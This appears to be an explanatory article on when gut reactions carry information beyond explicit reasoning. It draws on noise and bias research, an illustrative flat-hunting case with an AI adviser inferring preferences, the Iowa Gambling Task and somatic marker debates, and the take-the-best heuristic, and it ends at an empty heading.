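# When gut reactions carry information that explicit reasoning lacks

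## What is a gut reaction, and what information could it carry?

A gut reaction is a quick felt judgement or evaluation that the person having it cannot fully explain. Hunch, instinct and intuition are everyday names for much the same thing. For example, a doctor may feel uneasy about a child who has only a mild fever, or a chess master may see the right move before working out why it is right. Psychologists study where such feelings come from and how often they are correct. Doctors, managers and courts have to decide how much weight to give them, and lately so do engineers building AI systems that must work out what their users want.

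Researchers have never settled on one definition of intuition. *Pathfinding*, a 2025 paper on the neuroscience of intuition, cites a count of at least twenty. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposes that an intuition is a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness and has an unconscious rationale. The condition about experience is contentious because it makes intuitions well founded more or less by definition and excludes a snap dislike of a stranger's accent, which may feel much the same. The broader term "gut reaction" covers both, so a particular gut reaction may or may not have any basis.

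Descartes and Kant looked to intuition for certain knowledge. According to Gigerenzer, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz and later the psychologist Egon Brunswik replaced that view with one of uncertain inference, in which people have no direct access to the world and must work from cues. A cue is a feature of a situation that is statistically related to something the person cares about. A musty smell is a cue to mould, although some musty rooms only need airing. People can apparently use cues they cannot name. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, defines unconscious knowledge as knowledge that shows only in how someone performs a task, without their being aware of using it. For example, native English speakers hear at once that "I could not agree to you" is wrong, though many could not state the rule.

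An explicit reasoner decides from stated reasons and recorded facts rather than from a hunch. This can be the same person who had the hunch, working through a list of pros and cons an hour later, or an outside analyst or an AI.

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (Type 1, or System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2, or System 2). Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 2 by its use of hypothetical reasoning and its reliance on working memory, the limited store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Type 1 doesn't rely on working memory and supplies a default answer, which Type 2 may override. They call it a persistent fallacy that Type 1 is responsible for all the bad thinking and Type 2 for the correct answers. How well Type 1 works depends largely on the environment. A benign environment contains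 useful cues that the person has practiced using, and nobody in it is exploiting people who rely on them. In a hostile environment, the usable cues are missing, or other people have arranged them for their own advantage, as supermarkets do with floor space. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023), when people answer a reasoning problem quickly and then get a chance to rethink it, the great majority of their final analytical answers are the same as their first answers.

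### Signal, bias and noise

The signal in a gut reaction is the part that tracks a real cue or preference, and the rest is error. Bias is systematic error, which pushes reactions the same way each time, while noise is random variation unrelated to the case at hand. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain the difference with a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because of a bent gunsight, while a noisy team's shots scatter all around it. Someone looking at the back of the targets, where no bull's-eye is visible, can see the scatter but not the bias.

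The two add up in a simple way. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a 2024 paper that applies these ideas to cancer treatment, gives the formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a woman visits the same flat on five days and scores it 5, 6, 4, 5 and 5 out of ten. Her reflective judgement, the view she would hold after unhurried and informed thought, is a 7. Her average score is 5, so her bias is −2, which squares to 4. The variance of her scores, which is their mean squared distance from their own average, is 0.4. Their mean squared distance from 7 is 4.4, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Anyone with the five scores can calculate the variance, but they would also need to know her reflective judgement to calculate the bias.

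The noise in one person's judgements can be large. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Judgements can also vary with conditions that should be irrelevant. Kahneman mentions in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature. He points out in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that noise shows up only across a set of judgements, so a single reaction can't reveal it.

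In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony limits the word "noise" to unwanted variability. If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, but two people who disagree about whether a dark bedroom is pleasant may both be right about what they like.

Careful thought does not reliably remove bias either. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023) describes problems that required people to combine evidence about a case with a base rate, which is how common something is to begin with. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors, but they consistently gave the base rate slightly too little weight. Because their errors were in the same direction, they did not cancel out, and the average answer of these participants was further from the correct one than that of less reflective participants.

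### A flat-hunter who cannot say why

Suppose a woman views a flat to rent on a wet day. The rent is within her budget, the rooms are large and there is a tram stop outside, but when she steps into the hall she recoils and cannot say why. Her adviser, who could be a friend or a piece of software, wants her to end up somewhere she will be glad to live.

One possible cause is a smell of damp too faint for her to notice as a smell. In that case the reaction carries information about the world. The adviser should check by asking about past leaks, looking behind the wardrobe and getting a moisture reading. If the walls are wet, she has a reason she can state and use in bargaining.

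A smell that people don't notice can change how much they like a face, according to an experiment by Li and colleagues described in Charles Spence's 2021 review, *The scent of attraction and the smell of success*. Participants sniffed a bottle containing an odour near the limit of detection, reported whether they smelled anything, and then rated how likeable a neutral face was. The odour shifted the ratings only among the 15 people who could not detect it better than chance, and a sweat-like smell made them like the faces less. The groups were small, and the experiment tested reactions to faces, not flats. *No Effect of Ambient Odor on the Affective Appraisal* reports that an ambient smell made no difference to how people felt about a desktop virtual environment. The odour in Li's bottles also had nothing to do with the faces, so the shift in liking was a mistake. An unnoticed smell in a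 flat would mislead in the same way if it came from a bin in the street, but would be informative if it came from the flat's wall.

Or the flat may be dim, and she may dislike dim rooms without ever having put that into words. In this case her reaction expresses a preference, and there is no hidden fact to check. The adviser should respect the preference and help her name it, so that she can add "plenty of daylight" to her search. Telling her that most tenants find the light adequate would not help.

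The agent's accent has no bearing on the walls, the rent or the neighbours, and the agent will not be living in the flat. If she recoils whenever an agent speaks that way, her reaction is a systematic error and a prejudice. A good adviser would try to keep it out of the decision, for instance by arranging a viewing with a different agent or going through the floor plan with her at home. The line between a bias and a taste is not always sharp, since both are stable dispositions. Here, she would probably disown her response to the accent if she saw what was causing it, but she would stand by her wish for daylight. The agent also has a claim to fair treatment, whatever she prefers.

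Finally, she may just be in a bad mood because of the rain. Her reaction is then noise, and she can correct for it by viewing the flat again on another day, if it is still available. A second viewing would do little about the other causes, because the damp, the dim rooms and, if the same agent shows her round, the accent will still be there.

In practice, the causes of her reaction mix. Rain that spoils her mood also darkens the rooms and may bring out the smell of damp, so returning in sunshine could improve her mood but also hide some of the flat's faults. Her dislike of the accent might make her look harder for faults, and she might find a real one. So even if an adviser finds some prejudice in her reaction, the flat may still have something wrong with it.

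### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Suppose the adviser is an AI that knows only her behaviour: the listings she opened, the flats she viewed and the ones she turned down. Using a person's choices, ratings or other behaviour to estimate what they want is called preference inference. One version in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares to the economists' practice of inferring preferences from people's choices. The AI represents what she wants as a reward function, a numerical description that might add points for a short commute and for a balcony, and subtract points for every extra £100 of rent. It looks for the point values that would best explain her past choices, then uses them to pick the next flats to show her.

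An AI's conclusions about what people want depend on how it assumes their wants lead to choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) observe that the usual assumption is that people choose the best option apart from random slips, which leaves no room for systematic bias. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system built on the usual assumption could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

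They also built a small simulated town in which an agent goes to a doughnut shop on two of three trips and to a vegetarian café on the other. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their own model, which accounts for the temptation of a nearby treat, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. That conclusion is weak, but it is the opposite of what the first model infers from the same trips.

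The flat-hunter refused a roomy, affordable flat beside a tram stop. If she refused because of damp, an AI that takes the refusal at face value may give lower rankings to flats with large rooms or nearby tram stops. It would then hold back dry flats that she would love and keep offering damp ones elsewhere. If she refused because of the agent's accent, the AI might learn to steer her away from agents who speak that way, turning a passing prejudice into a search filter. If she refused because it was raining that afternoon, she loses a whole class of suitable flats. An AI that instead treats unexplained refusals as mistakes also fails, because it would keep recommending dim flats to someone who wants light.

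Some misreading of this kind is unavoidable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of error. It also notes that inferred preferences may not have to match an expert's real ones if the aim is only to imitate the expert. The match matters a great deal, though, when an assistant is choosing a home for someone.

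### Being accurate and adding something

Whether a reaction is accurate overall is a separate question from whether it adds anything to what is already known. If a surveyor has already measured every wall, the flat-hunter could ignore her recoil without loss, even if it coincides with damp nine times out of ten. A recoil that is a false alarm nine times out of ten may still be worth the wasted inspections if on the tenth occasion it leads her to a leak the survey missed. The added information in a reaction is what it reveals about an outcome beyond all the recorded facts. The formal test compares predictions made from those facts with and without the reaction. Tastes work in a similar way, so her dislike of dim rooms is new information to the adviser only if "bright" is not already on her list.

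A doctor's gut feeling can predict an outcome while adding little to the facts already recorded. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Of the children who prompted that feeling, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others, and their odds of admission were 2.47 times as high. After the researchers adjusted for recorded facts such as wheeze, age and vomiting, the ratio fell to 1.11. The gut feeling seems to have been largely a summary of signs already on the form, since crackles in the chest alone raised the odds of a gut feeling more than fourteenfold. However, only 78 children were admitted, and the uncertainty around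 the 1.11 runs from 0.65 to 1.89, so the feeling may still have added a modest amount of information.

An earlier study led by Ann Van den Bruel suggests otherwise. According to Pulse Today, a magazine for British GPs, about 0.2% of children whose illness doctors had assessed as not severe were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling would have caught two of the six missed cases, but raised 44 false alarms. On those figures, a child who prompted the feeling had about a one in 23 chance of serious infection, compared with one in 500 for the whole group, though six cases is a very small sample. When Turnbull and colleagues similarly counted only gut feelings about children who did not seem seriously ill, they found no clear link with admission, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

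GPs' gut feelings help predict cancer, but it is unclear whether they add information to what is already in the patient's notes. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling, though only 199 of the 3,155 patients concerned had cancer. These odds were not adjusted for symptoms already in the notes. There is some reason to think the gut feelings did add information, because GPs described reacting to a patient's colour, or to the way someone sat or spoke, and these details rarely reach the medical record, where someone reasoning from the record alone could use them.

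## Can people learn cues that they cannot put into words?

A GP who reacts to the way a patient sits must have learned that sitting that way goes with illness, probably without setting out to learn it. Psychologists call this implicit learning: picking up a pattern without intending to and without being able to state it. They mostly study it with made-up material, because an experimenter who invents the pattern knows exactly what there is to learn and can compare what participants do with what they say.

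### Artificial grammars

The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the best-known method in 1967. He used a small set of rules, called an artificial grammar, to generate strings of letters, and asked people to memorise some of the strings without mentioning the rules. Afterwards he told them that the strings had followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed the same rules. People did this better than chance, but they could not say what the rules were.

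It is harder to say what they had learned. Suppose every string in a toy grammar starts with M, continues with one or more Ts and ends in V or XR. Someone who has memorised MTV, MTTV and MTXR will probably accept MTTTV and reject MVTT. She may have absorbed the rules, or she may only have noticed that MT, TT and TV are familiar pairs and that MV and VT are not. Knowing such fragments would be enough to sort most strings, and this knowledge could be entirely conscious. Yet if the experimenter asked her for the rules, she would truthfully say that she doesn't know any.

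To test whether people learn more than fragments, researchers keep the grammar but change the letters, so that MTTV might become BKKF. This removes the familiar pairs and leaves only a more abstract pattern. According to Augusto, Reber found that people still had an advantage in memorising strings when the letters changed but the grammar stayed the same, and other researchers also found good transfer to new letters. But transfer is usually incomplete, even when people know which new letter stands for which old one, so some of what they learn seems to depend on how the particular letters look or sound. Even successful transfer does not prove that people have learned rules, since someone who remembers MTTV could accept BKKF just because it also has a double letter in the middle.

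How far one can trust a gut reaction in a new setting depends partly on whether the person learned a general relationship or only particular examples. A doctor who learned how posture relates to pain could apply that to patients of any age, but one who learned only what a few sick toddlers looked like might misjudge teenagers. Augusto describes unconscious knowledge as inflexible and notes that performance can collapse when experimenters alter the task.

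People can also learn more than they can explain in tasks without grammars. In experiments by Berry and Broadbent that Augusto describes, people who practised controlling a complex simulated system got better at it, but their ability to describe what they were doing did not improve as much.

### Testing for awareness

To show that learning is unconscious, a researcher must find that people do better than chance on the task and no better than chance on a test of awareness. But people will also score at chance on a poor awareness test, whatever they know.

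A test can fail by asking about the wrong thing. If participants learned letter pairs and the experimenter asks about rules, they will seem ignorant of something they know. The psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John made this objection in a 1994 review of the field. A test can also be too blunt to detect a half-formed suspicion, since someone who has one may well answer "no" when asked whether she noticed anything.

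Many awareness tests also involve too few people. A popular task called contextual cuing illustrates the problem. Participants search for a tilted T among L shapes (Vicente-Conesa, Giménez-Fernández and colleagues, 2022, *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious*). Some arrangements of letters repeat, and people find the T faster in these than in new ones. Yet when researchers later ask them to tell the repeated arrangements from new ones, they rarely do better than chance.

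Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of this task, which included 181 statistical analyses of awareness tests. They also pooled 67 experiments that had each found no significant awareness. According to *Regressive research*, the pooled participants did show some awareness, scoring an average of 0.16 standard deviations above chance (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average statistical power of the tests was about 0.2, so a typical test would miss a real effect about four times out of five. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need roughly 300 participants to detect an effect of 0.16 four times out of five.

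The pooled result suggests that participants had some conscious knowledge of the repeated arrangements, but it does not show that this knowledge made them faster. Most of the gain in speed could have come from something else.

Researchers sometimes remove everyone who passes the awareness test and check whether the rest still show learning. Vicente-Conesa and colleagues object that the tests are too unreliable for this. In the task they study, a brightly coloured distractor appears more often in one of eight places on the screen, and participants later say which. Someone with a roughly correct idea may choose a place next to the correct one and count as unaware. The team therefore planned to check whether people who chose the wrong place tended to choose one near the correct place. They also used a six-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question, and recruited about 80 people per experiment,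 compared with an average of 23 in several earlier studies.

In a related task, the target appears more often in one quarter of the screen. *Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?* cites larger studies and pooled analyses in which people consciously noticed the imbalance, noticed when it ended, and still remembered which quarter had been favoured.

Another approach is to time people's responses without asking them what they know. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, did this in three experiments. In the first, 28 adults saw six nonsense words, heard three of them one after another and clicked on each as fast as they could. The first word determined the third. For example, a sequence that began with "bek" ended with "jat", whichever of 24 words came between them. Anyone who had learned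 this pattern should have clicked on the third word faster, and slowed down when the experimenters broke it. The second experiment used the names of familiar objects and the third used abstract shapes.

Jenkins and colleagues saw little evidence of learning in their three experiments, although two earlier studies with similar methods had found it. They conclude that these tasks were not an effective way to measure implicit learning, which leaves open whether people learned or could have learned. A small effect could also go undetected in a group of 28, just as it could in a small awareness test. Simpler timing tasks have had better results. When people touch a series of places on a screen, they get faster at predictable sequences than at random ones, though this may be closer to a motor skill than to learning which words go together.

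People often learn more than they report when asked an open question. The claim that they have no conscious access to what they learned rests largely on tests that could easily have missed such access.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Sorting strings of letters involves little emotion, so these experiments don't explain why hunches come with feelings. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed an explanation based on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, low and near the middle. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were impaired and they made bad decisions in their personal and social lives. Damasio suggested that people normally use these reactions to make decisions.

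According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, a good or bad outcome causes an emotional reaction in the body, such as sweating or a faster heartbeat, and the brain learns to associate this reaction with the option that led to the outcome. When the person later considers a similar option, some of the reaction returns before they choose, and this returning feeling is the somatic marker. A negative marker works as an "alarm bell", as Damasio put it, while a positive one makes the option attractive. For example, someone who spent a winter coughing in a damp flat might tense up on entering another damp flat, without thinking of the first.

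Under the hypothesis, a marker need not be conscious or involve the body at the time. The brain can represent a bodily state without producing it, through an "as-if" loop. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes reactions to something present, such as a snake on the path, from reactions to a thought or memory of it. Both can produce markers, through partly different brain regions.

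### The Iowa Gambling Task

To study such patients and test the hypothesis, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a loss. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

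| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 each | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money overall. Players don't know this, and they don't know that the game ends after 100 cards. At first the bad decks look better. Deck B pays $100 a card with no losses until the ninth card, which costs $1,250. Players have to learn from experience to give up the larger gains.

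Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues reported their best-known experiment with the game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They compared healthy people with patients who had prefrontal damage. During play, they measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it.

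*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes how healthy players learned to tell good decks of cards from bad ones. They had met their first losses by about card 10, but until about card 50 they said they had no idea what was going on. During this time they began to sweat more in the five seconds before drawing from a bad deck, and began to favour the good decks. At about card 50 they expressed a hunch that the bad decks, A and B, were riskier. By about card 80, many could explain which decks were good and why. Three in ten of the healthy players could never explain this, but they still had the skin responses and still chose well.

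The patients' skin responded after they won or lost, but it never began to respond before they drew from a bad deck, and they kept choosing badly. This was true even of the patients who had worked out which decks were bad. The researchers concluded that in healthy people "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does", and that knowledge without such biases may not be enough for good choices.

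The patients' results suggest that a person can know which option is better and still fail to act on it. The evidence for unconscious guidance in healthy players is weaker because it depends on the period before card 50, when neither the preference for good decks nor the difference in skin responses was statistically significant.

### What did the players know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the 1997 questions were too vague. "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" may not bring out a suspicion that the player still considers tentative. They had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 play with detailed ones. With the detailed questions, players rated every deck, named the one they would choose if they had to stick to it, and estimated its average result. They also estimated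 how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss and how big the average loss was. The researchers used these answers to calculate what the player should expect from a card:

expected result = gain per card − (losing cards in ten ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who says that deck B pays $100 per card and loses $1,250 on one card in ten should expect to lose an average of $25 per card (100 − 125 = −25), which is correct.

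Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Because A and B really are ahead early in the game, they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average result for that player so far. At every pause, including the first, after card 20, most players' answers on every measure favoured one of these decks. Players knew which decks were better more reliably than they chose them. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. One woman chose well at three pauses when her figures favoured the wrong decks, but her explanation in words was good enough to account for her choices.

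The students who got the original questions seemed to know much less. Under generous scoring, 88% of them reached a hunch, on average at card 43, similar to the 1997 result. They did not play significantly worse, drawing an average of 58.6 cards from decks C and D, compared with 63.55 for the students who got detailed questions. Much of the difference in apparent knowledge therefore probably came from how the experimenters asked. Some also came from the new definition of a good deck, since a player who favoured deck B at card 20 could now count as knowing the right strategy.

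Players who can give reasons for a choice may not have used those reasons to make it, since they might have worked out their estimates only when asked. Maia and McClelland accept this and say that unconscious biases may still play a part, but they argue that such biases are not needed to explain how healthy people play.

Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis is about emotional signals, which may be conscious or unconscious, and that a player can have both a marker and good reasons. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly observes that critics seem to assume markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. This reply defends the general hypothesis but gives up the most striking part of the 1997 claim.

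They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad had no skin responses, if knowledge causes those responses. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might cut the connection from knowledge to both the body and behaviour. They also offered another explanation of the patients' poor play. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients then did about as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients' difficulty was in giving up a deck they had preferred early on.

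Bechara and colleagues answered that giving up a favourite deck itself requires an emotional signal to stop, which they regard as a somatic marker. They added that the patients did leave a bad deck after a loss, but went back to it sooner and more often than healthy players. But if any signal to stop counts as a marker, the hypothesis becomes very hard to disprove.

The sweating is similarly hard to interpret. In the original game, the bad decks also had the biggest swings between winning and losing. Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the biggest swings instead. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, even though they clearly preferred those decks. Sweating may therefore show that a choice is risky rather than bad. Bechara and the Damasios suggested that players in the changed game were having positive markers. But if people sweat before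 both good and bad choices, they cannot tell from the sweating alone which choice to make.

### Frequent losses and large losses

Chiu and colleagues went back to Maia and McClelland's data and counted how often players drew from each deck:

| Questions asked | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.40 | 27.00 | 30.65 | 27.95 |
| Detailed | 14.50 | 21.95 | 30.95 | 32.60 |

Decks A and B lose equally in the long run, but players avoided A much more. With the original questions, they drew from B about as often as from the two good decks. Chiu and colleagues argue that players were responding to how often a deck lost money, since half of A's cards carry a loss, compared with only one in ten of B's. In their view, the data don't support the idea that emotion guided players to the best long-term choice, or that players consciously knew what it was.

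This is somewhat overstated. With four decks, random play would give 25 cards from each, so neither group favoured deck B much. The totals also include the early part of the game, when B really was ahead. But players commonly show no aversion to B. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that players chose B as often as D. They also describe a simple model, in which players stay with a deck after a win and leave it after a loss, that fits the choices better than one common model of gradual learning.

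People may thus learn a real cue and still be misled by it. They can easily learn from experience how often a deck produces losses, but this is a poor guide to how much the deck costs them overall when the losses differ so much in size. People who rely on gut reactions based on experience could misjudge rare disasters outside the laboratory in the same way.

The detailed questions may also have helped players notice what was wrong with deck B, as Chiu and colleagues suggest, although the difference between the groups was not significant. Asking people about their choices can change what they choose, and in some experiments giving reasons has made choices worse.

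### Does the body react first?

Maia and McClelland did not measure skin responses, so they could not show whether the body reacted before players knew anything useful. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated Maia and McClelland's experiment with electrodes on two of each player's fingers. The 32 players were mostly postgraduate students and played for real money. Half answered the original questions and half the detailed ones. Players had to wait five seconds and consider their choice before every draw, to allow time to measure a response.

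After about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. They drew significantly more from the good decks only after they showed this knowledge. Their skin responses ahead of a draw did not differ between good and bad decks, either before or after that point.

The figure of 40 cards depends on how one scores the answers. If a player's first correct rating counts, everyone who got the detailed questions knew a good deck, on average by card 22. If the player must keep rating correctly from then on, 80% qualified, on average at card 39. Fernie and Tunney note that many players identified a winning deck early but had trouble adjusting as A and B began to lose money. An early correct rating may therefore show only that a player knew which decks had paid so far, not which would pay in the end.

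One result could support the somatic marker hypothesis. The 27 players who eventually showed knowledge had stronger skin responses after losses from the bad decks before they showed it than afterwards. These early reactions may have been the first stage in forming a marker. But players may also have reacted less later because they had come to expect the losses.

Simonovic and colleagues combined the results of such studies in healthy people. Across 15 studies with 1,147 participants, the correlation between skin responses before a draw and success in the game was .22 (95% confidence interval .17 to .27), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in success. Most of these studies used the difference between a player's responses to good and bad decks. In eight studies with 678 participants, responses were stronger before bad decks than before good ones, but the effect was equivalent to a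 correlation of only .10, or about 1% of the variation.

A single study of 445 people has 40% of the weight in the analysis of success and 68% in the comparison of decks. In the deck comparison, two studies with 12 participants each found correlations of .73 and .77, while the other six found correlations from −.06 to .22. This pattern is expected if journals tend to publish small studies only when the results are striking, and Simonovic and colleagues think such publication bias is likely. They rated the 20 studies in their review as good quality overall, but none reported a power analysis, and only four reported using a standard protocol to measure skin responses. Half either modified the game or did not describe it in enough detail.

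Even a reliable correlation between skin responses and good play would not show which came first. In one experiment in the review, skin responses appeared only after people were already playing well. In a French study of 30 people, knowledge and skin responses were each correlated with better play but not with each other. We would expect this if each contributed separately, but a modest correlation between them could easily go undetected in such a small group.

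It is hard to say exactly when a player should change their mind in the original game, so Wright and Rakow (2023) used a simpler one in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*. Players chose between two buttons, each of which won or lost 10 points. One had a 50% chance of winning throughout. The other had a 70% chance for the first 40 rounds and a 30% chance for the remaining 60, so its average result dropped from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 4. Players saw the results of both buttons, including the one they had not chosen. A second study lasted 200 rounds, with changes after rounds 40 and 120.

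Each study had 36 participants. They learned to choose the better button and adjusted when the payoffs changed, though they played less well afterward. Their skin responses before choosing did not reliably predict good choices in either study. Wright and Rakow see little support for the hypothesis in these results, but they also call for much larger samples. A study would need about 160 people to detect a correlation of .22 four times out of five.

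Some clinical studies cited by Fernie and Tunney also suggest that people can learn the game without normal bodily responses. Defenders of the hypothesis can appeal to the "as-if" loop, in which the brain bypasses the body, but sweat measurements would then be a poor test of the hypothesis. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further, arguing that bodily responses have no important role in producing emotions or emotional feelings.

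### Sensing one's own body

If bodily reactions guide choices, people who sense them better should be more affected by them. Sensing one's internal state is called interoception. In a common test of it, people count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. According to *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making, but Affect Regret Rating*, people who do well on this test experience more intense emotional arousal in daily life.

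In 2010 Barnaby Dunn and colleagues reported that better interoception, the sensing of one's own body, helped intuitive choices when people's bodily responses before choosing favoured the profitable options, and hurt them when those responses favoured the losing ones. This is better evidence that the body matters than a simple correlation between sweating and success, because the effect of interoception depended on which options the bodily responses favoured. It also means that "listen to your body" is good advice only for people whose bodily responses have come to favour the better options.

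People who sense their bodies well may also differ in other ways, so a correlation between this skill and people's decisions does not show that training the skill would change those decisions. *People with higher interoceptive sensitivity are more altruistic* found that people with better interoception were more altruistic, but that improving people's interoception did not make them more so.

### Unconscious knowledge and incomplete reasons

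Researchers still disagree about whether people make good choices from wholly unconscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland suggested giving players a second task that occupies working memory. If unconscious knowledge guides their choices, the second task should barely worsen their play. Fernie and Tunney cite several studies in which people played worse when their working memory was occupied, which suggests that conscious thought normally contributes.

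Other results are harder to explain by conscious knowledge alone. Fernie and Tunney describe a study in which Persaud and colleagues had players bet on whether their choices would pay off. Players who were asked detailed questions began to bet sensibly earlier than those who were asked vague ones, but they did not start choosing good decks any earlier. Patients with amnesia can also learn to choose well if the game has no long delays between drawing a card and seeing the result. They may struggle to remember the draws they learned from, though they could still consciously like some decks.

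It takes much less evidence to show that a feeling can guide a choice before the person can fully explain it. The feeling may be entirely conscious, and the person may already have some reasons. The Iowa experiments support this claim fairly well. Using the original questions, Maia and McClelland confirmed that players chose well while they had only a hunch. The players in Fernie and Tunney's experiment mostly gave all four decks negative ratings, even though C and D made money, and many got the average results badly wrong. But they rated C and D as less bad than A and B, and chose them more often. They judged correctly which decks were better before they could correctly explain why.

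The main evidence against this is that most of Maia and McClelland's other players could give adequate figures when asked specific questions. Some apparent hunches may therefore have reasons behind them that people could state if asked the right questions. The evidence that the feeling works through sweating or other changes in the body is also weak. A player could instead remember a deck as unpleasant and avoid it.

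The adviser helping the flat-hunter may learn more from specific questions than from vague ones. She may say she has no idea why she recoiled, but find that she knows more than she thought when he asks her to rate the hall, kitchen and bedroom separately, or to say which room she would least like to sleep in. If she still can't explain the reaction, he should not conclude that it has no basis, because people can learn a useful comparison well before they can describe it correctly.

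## Why can a simple intuitive rule beat a fuller analysis?

People who judge by feel usually use only a few of the facts available to them, while someone reasoning explicitly can list and weigh them all, given enough time. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the available information, can be more accurate than methods that use all of it, even when people have all the information and time they need.

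Whether a simple rule is more accurate than a fuller analysis depends on how well the rule fits the environment in which someone uses it, which is called its ecological rationality. For example, a fielder who watches a high ball and runs so that the angle of his gaze stays constant will end up where the ball comes down, without having to estimate its speed, its spin or the wind. The same rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat.

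### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses yes-or-no cues, ranked by validity:

validity = correct inferences ÷ all inferences the cue allows

A cue allows an inference only when one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, collected nine cues for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Where only one of two cities had a football team in the top division, that city was the larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of .87. The rule has three steps:

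1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If only one city has the feature, stop looking. If not, go on to the next most valid cue.
3. Choose the city that has the feature, or guess if no cue separates the two.

Their data for Dortmund and Düsseldorf are as follows:

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Former exposition site | .91 | Yes | Yes |
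| Top-division football team | .87 | Yes | No |
| Intercity train line | .78 | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | .77 | No | Yes |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | No | Yes |
| University | .71 | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | Yes | No |
| In former East Germany | .51 | No | No |

The top two cues don't separate Dortmund from Düsseldorf, but the third does, so someone using take-the-best stops there and chooses Dortmund, which was larger (599,055 inhabitants to 575,794). Someone who counts features finds five for each city and has to guess. Someone who adds up the validities gets 3.83 for Dortmund and 3.92 for Düsseldorf, and wrongly chooses Düsseldorf.

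The rule often fails too. It favours Hannover over Bremen because only Hannover had been an exposition site, but Bremen was larger. Counting features or adding validities gives the same wrong answer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of cities. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the cues to best fit known cases, was right 65.7% of the time. The regression had the true populations of all 83 cities, so this comparison did not test how well either method predicts new cases.

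### The recognition heuristic

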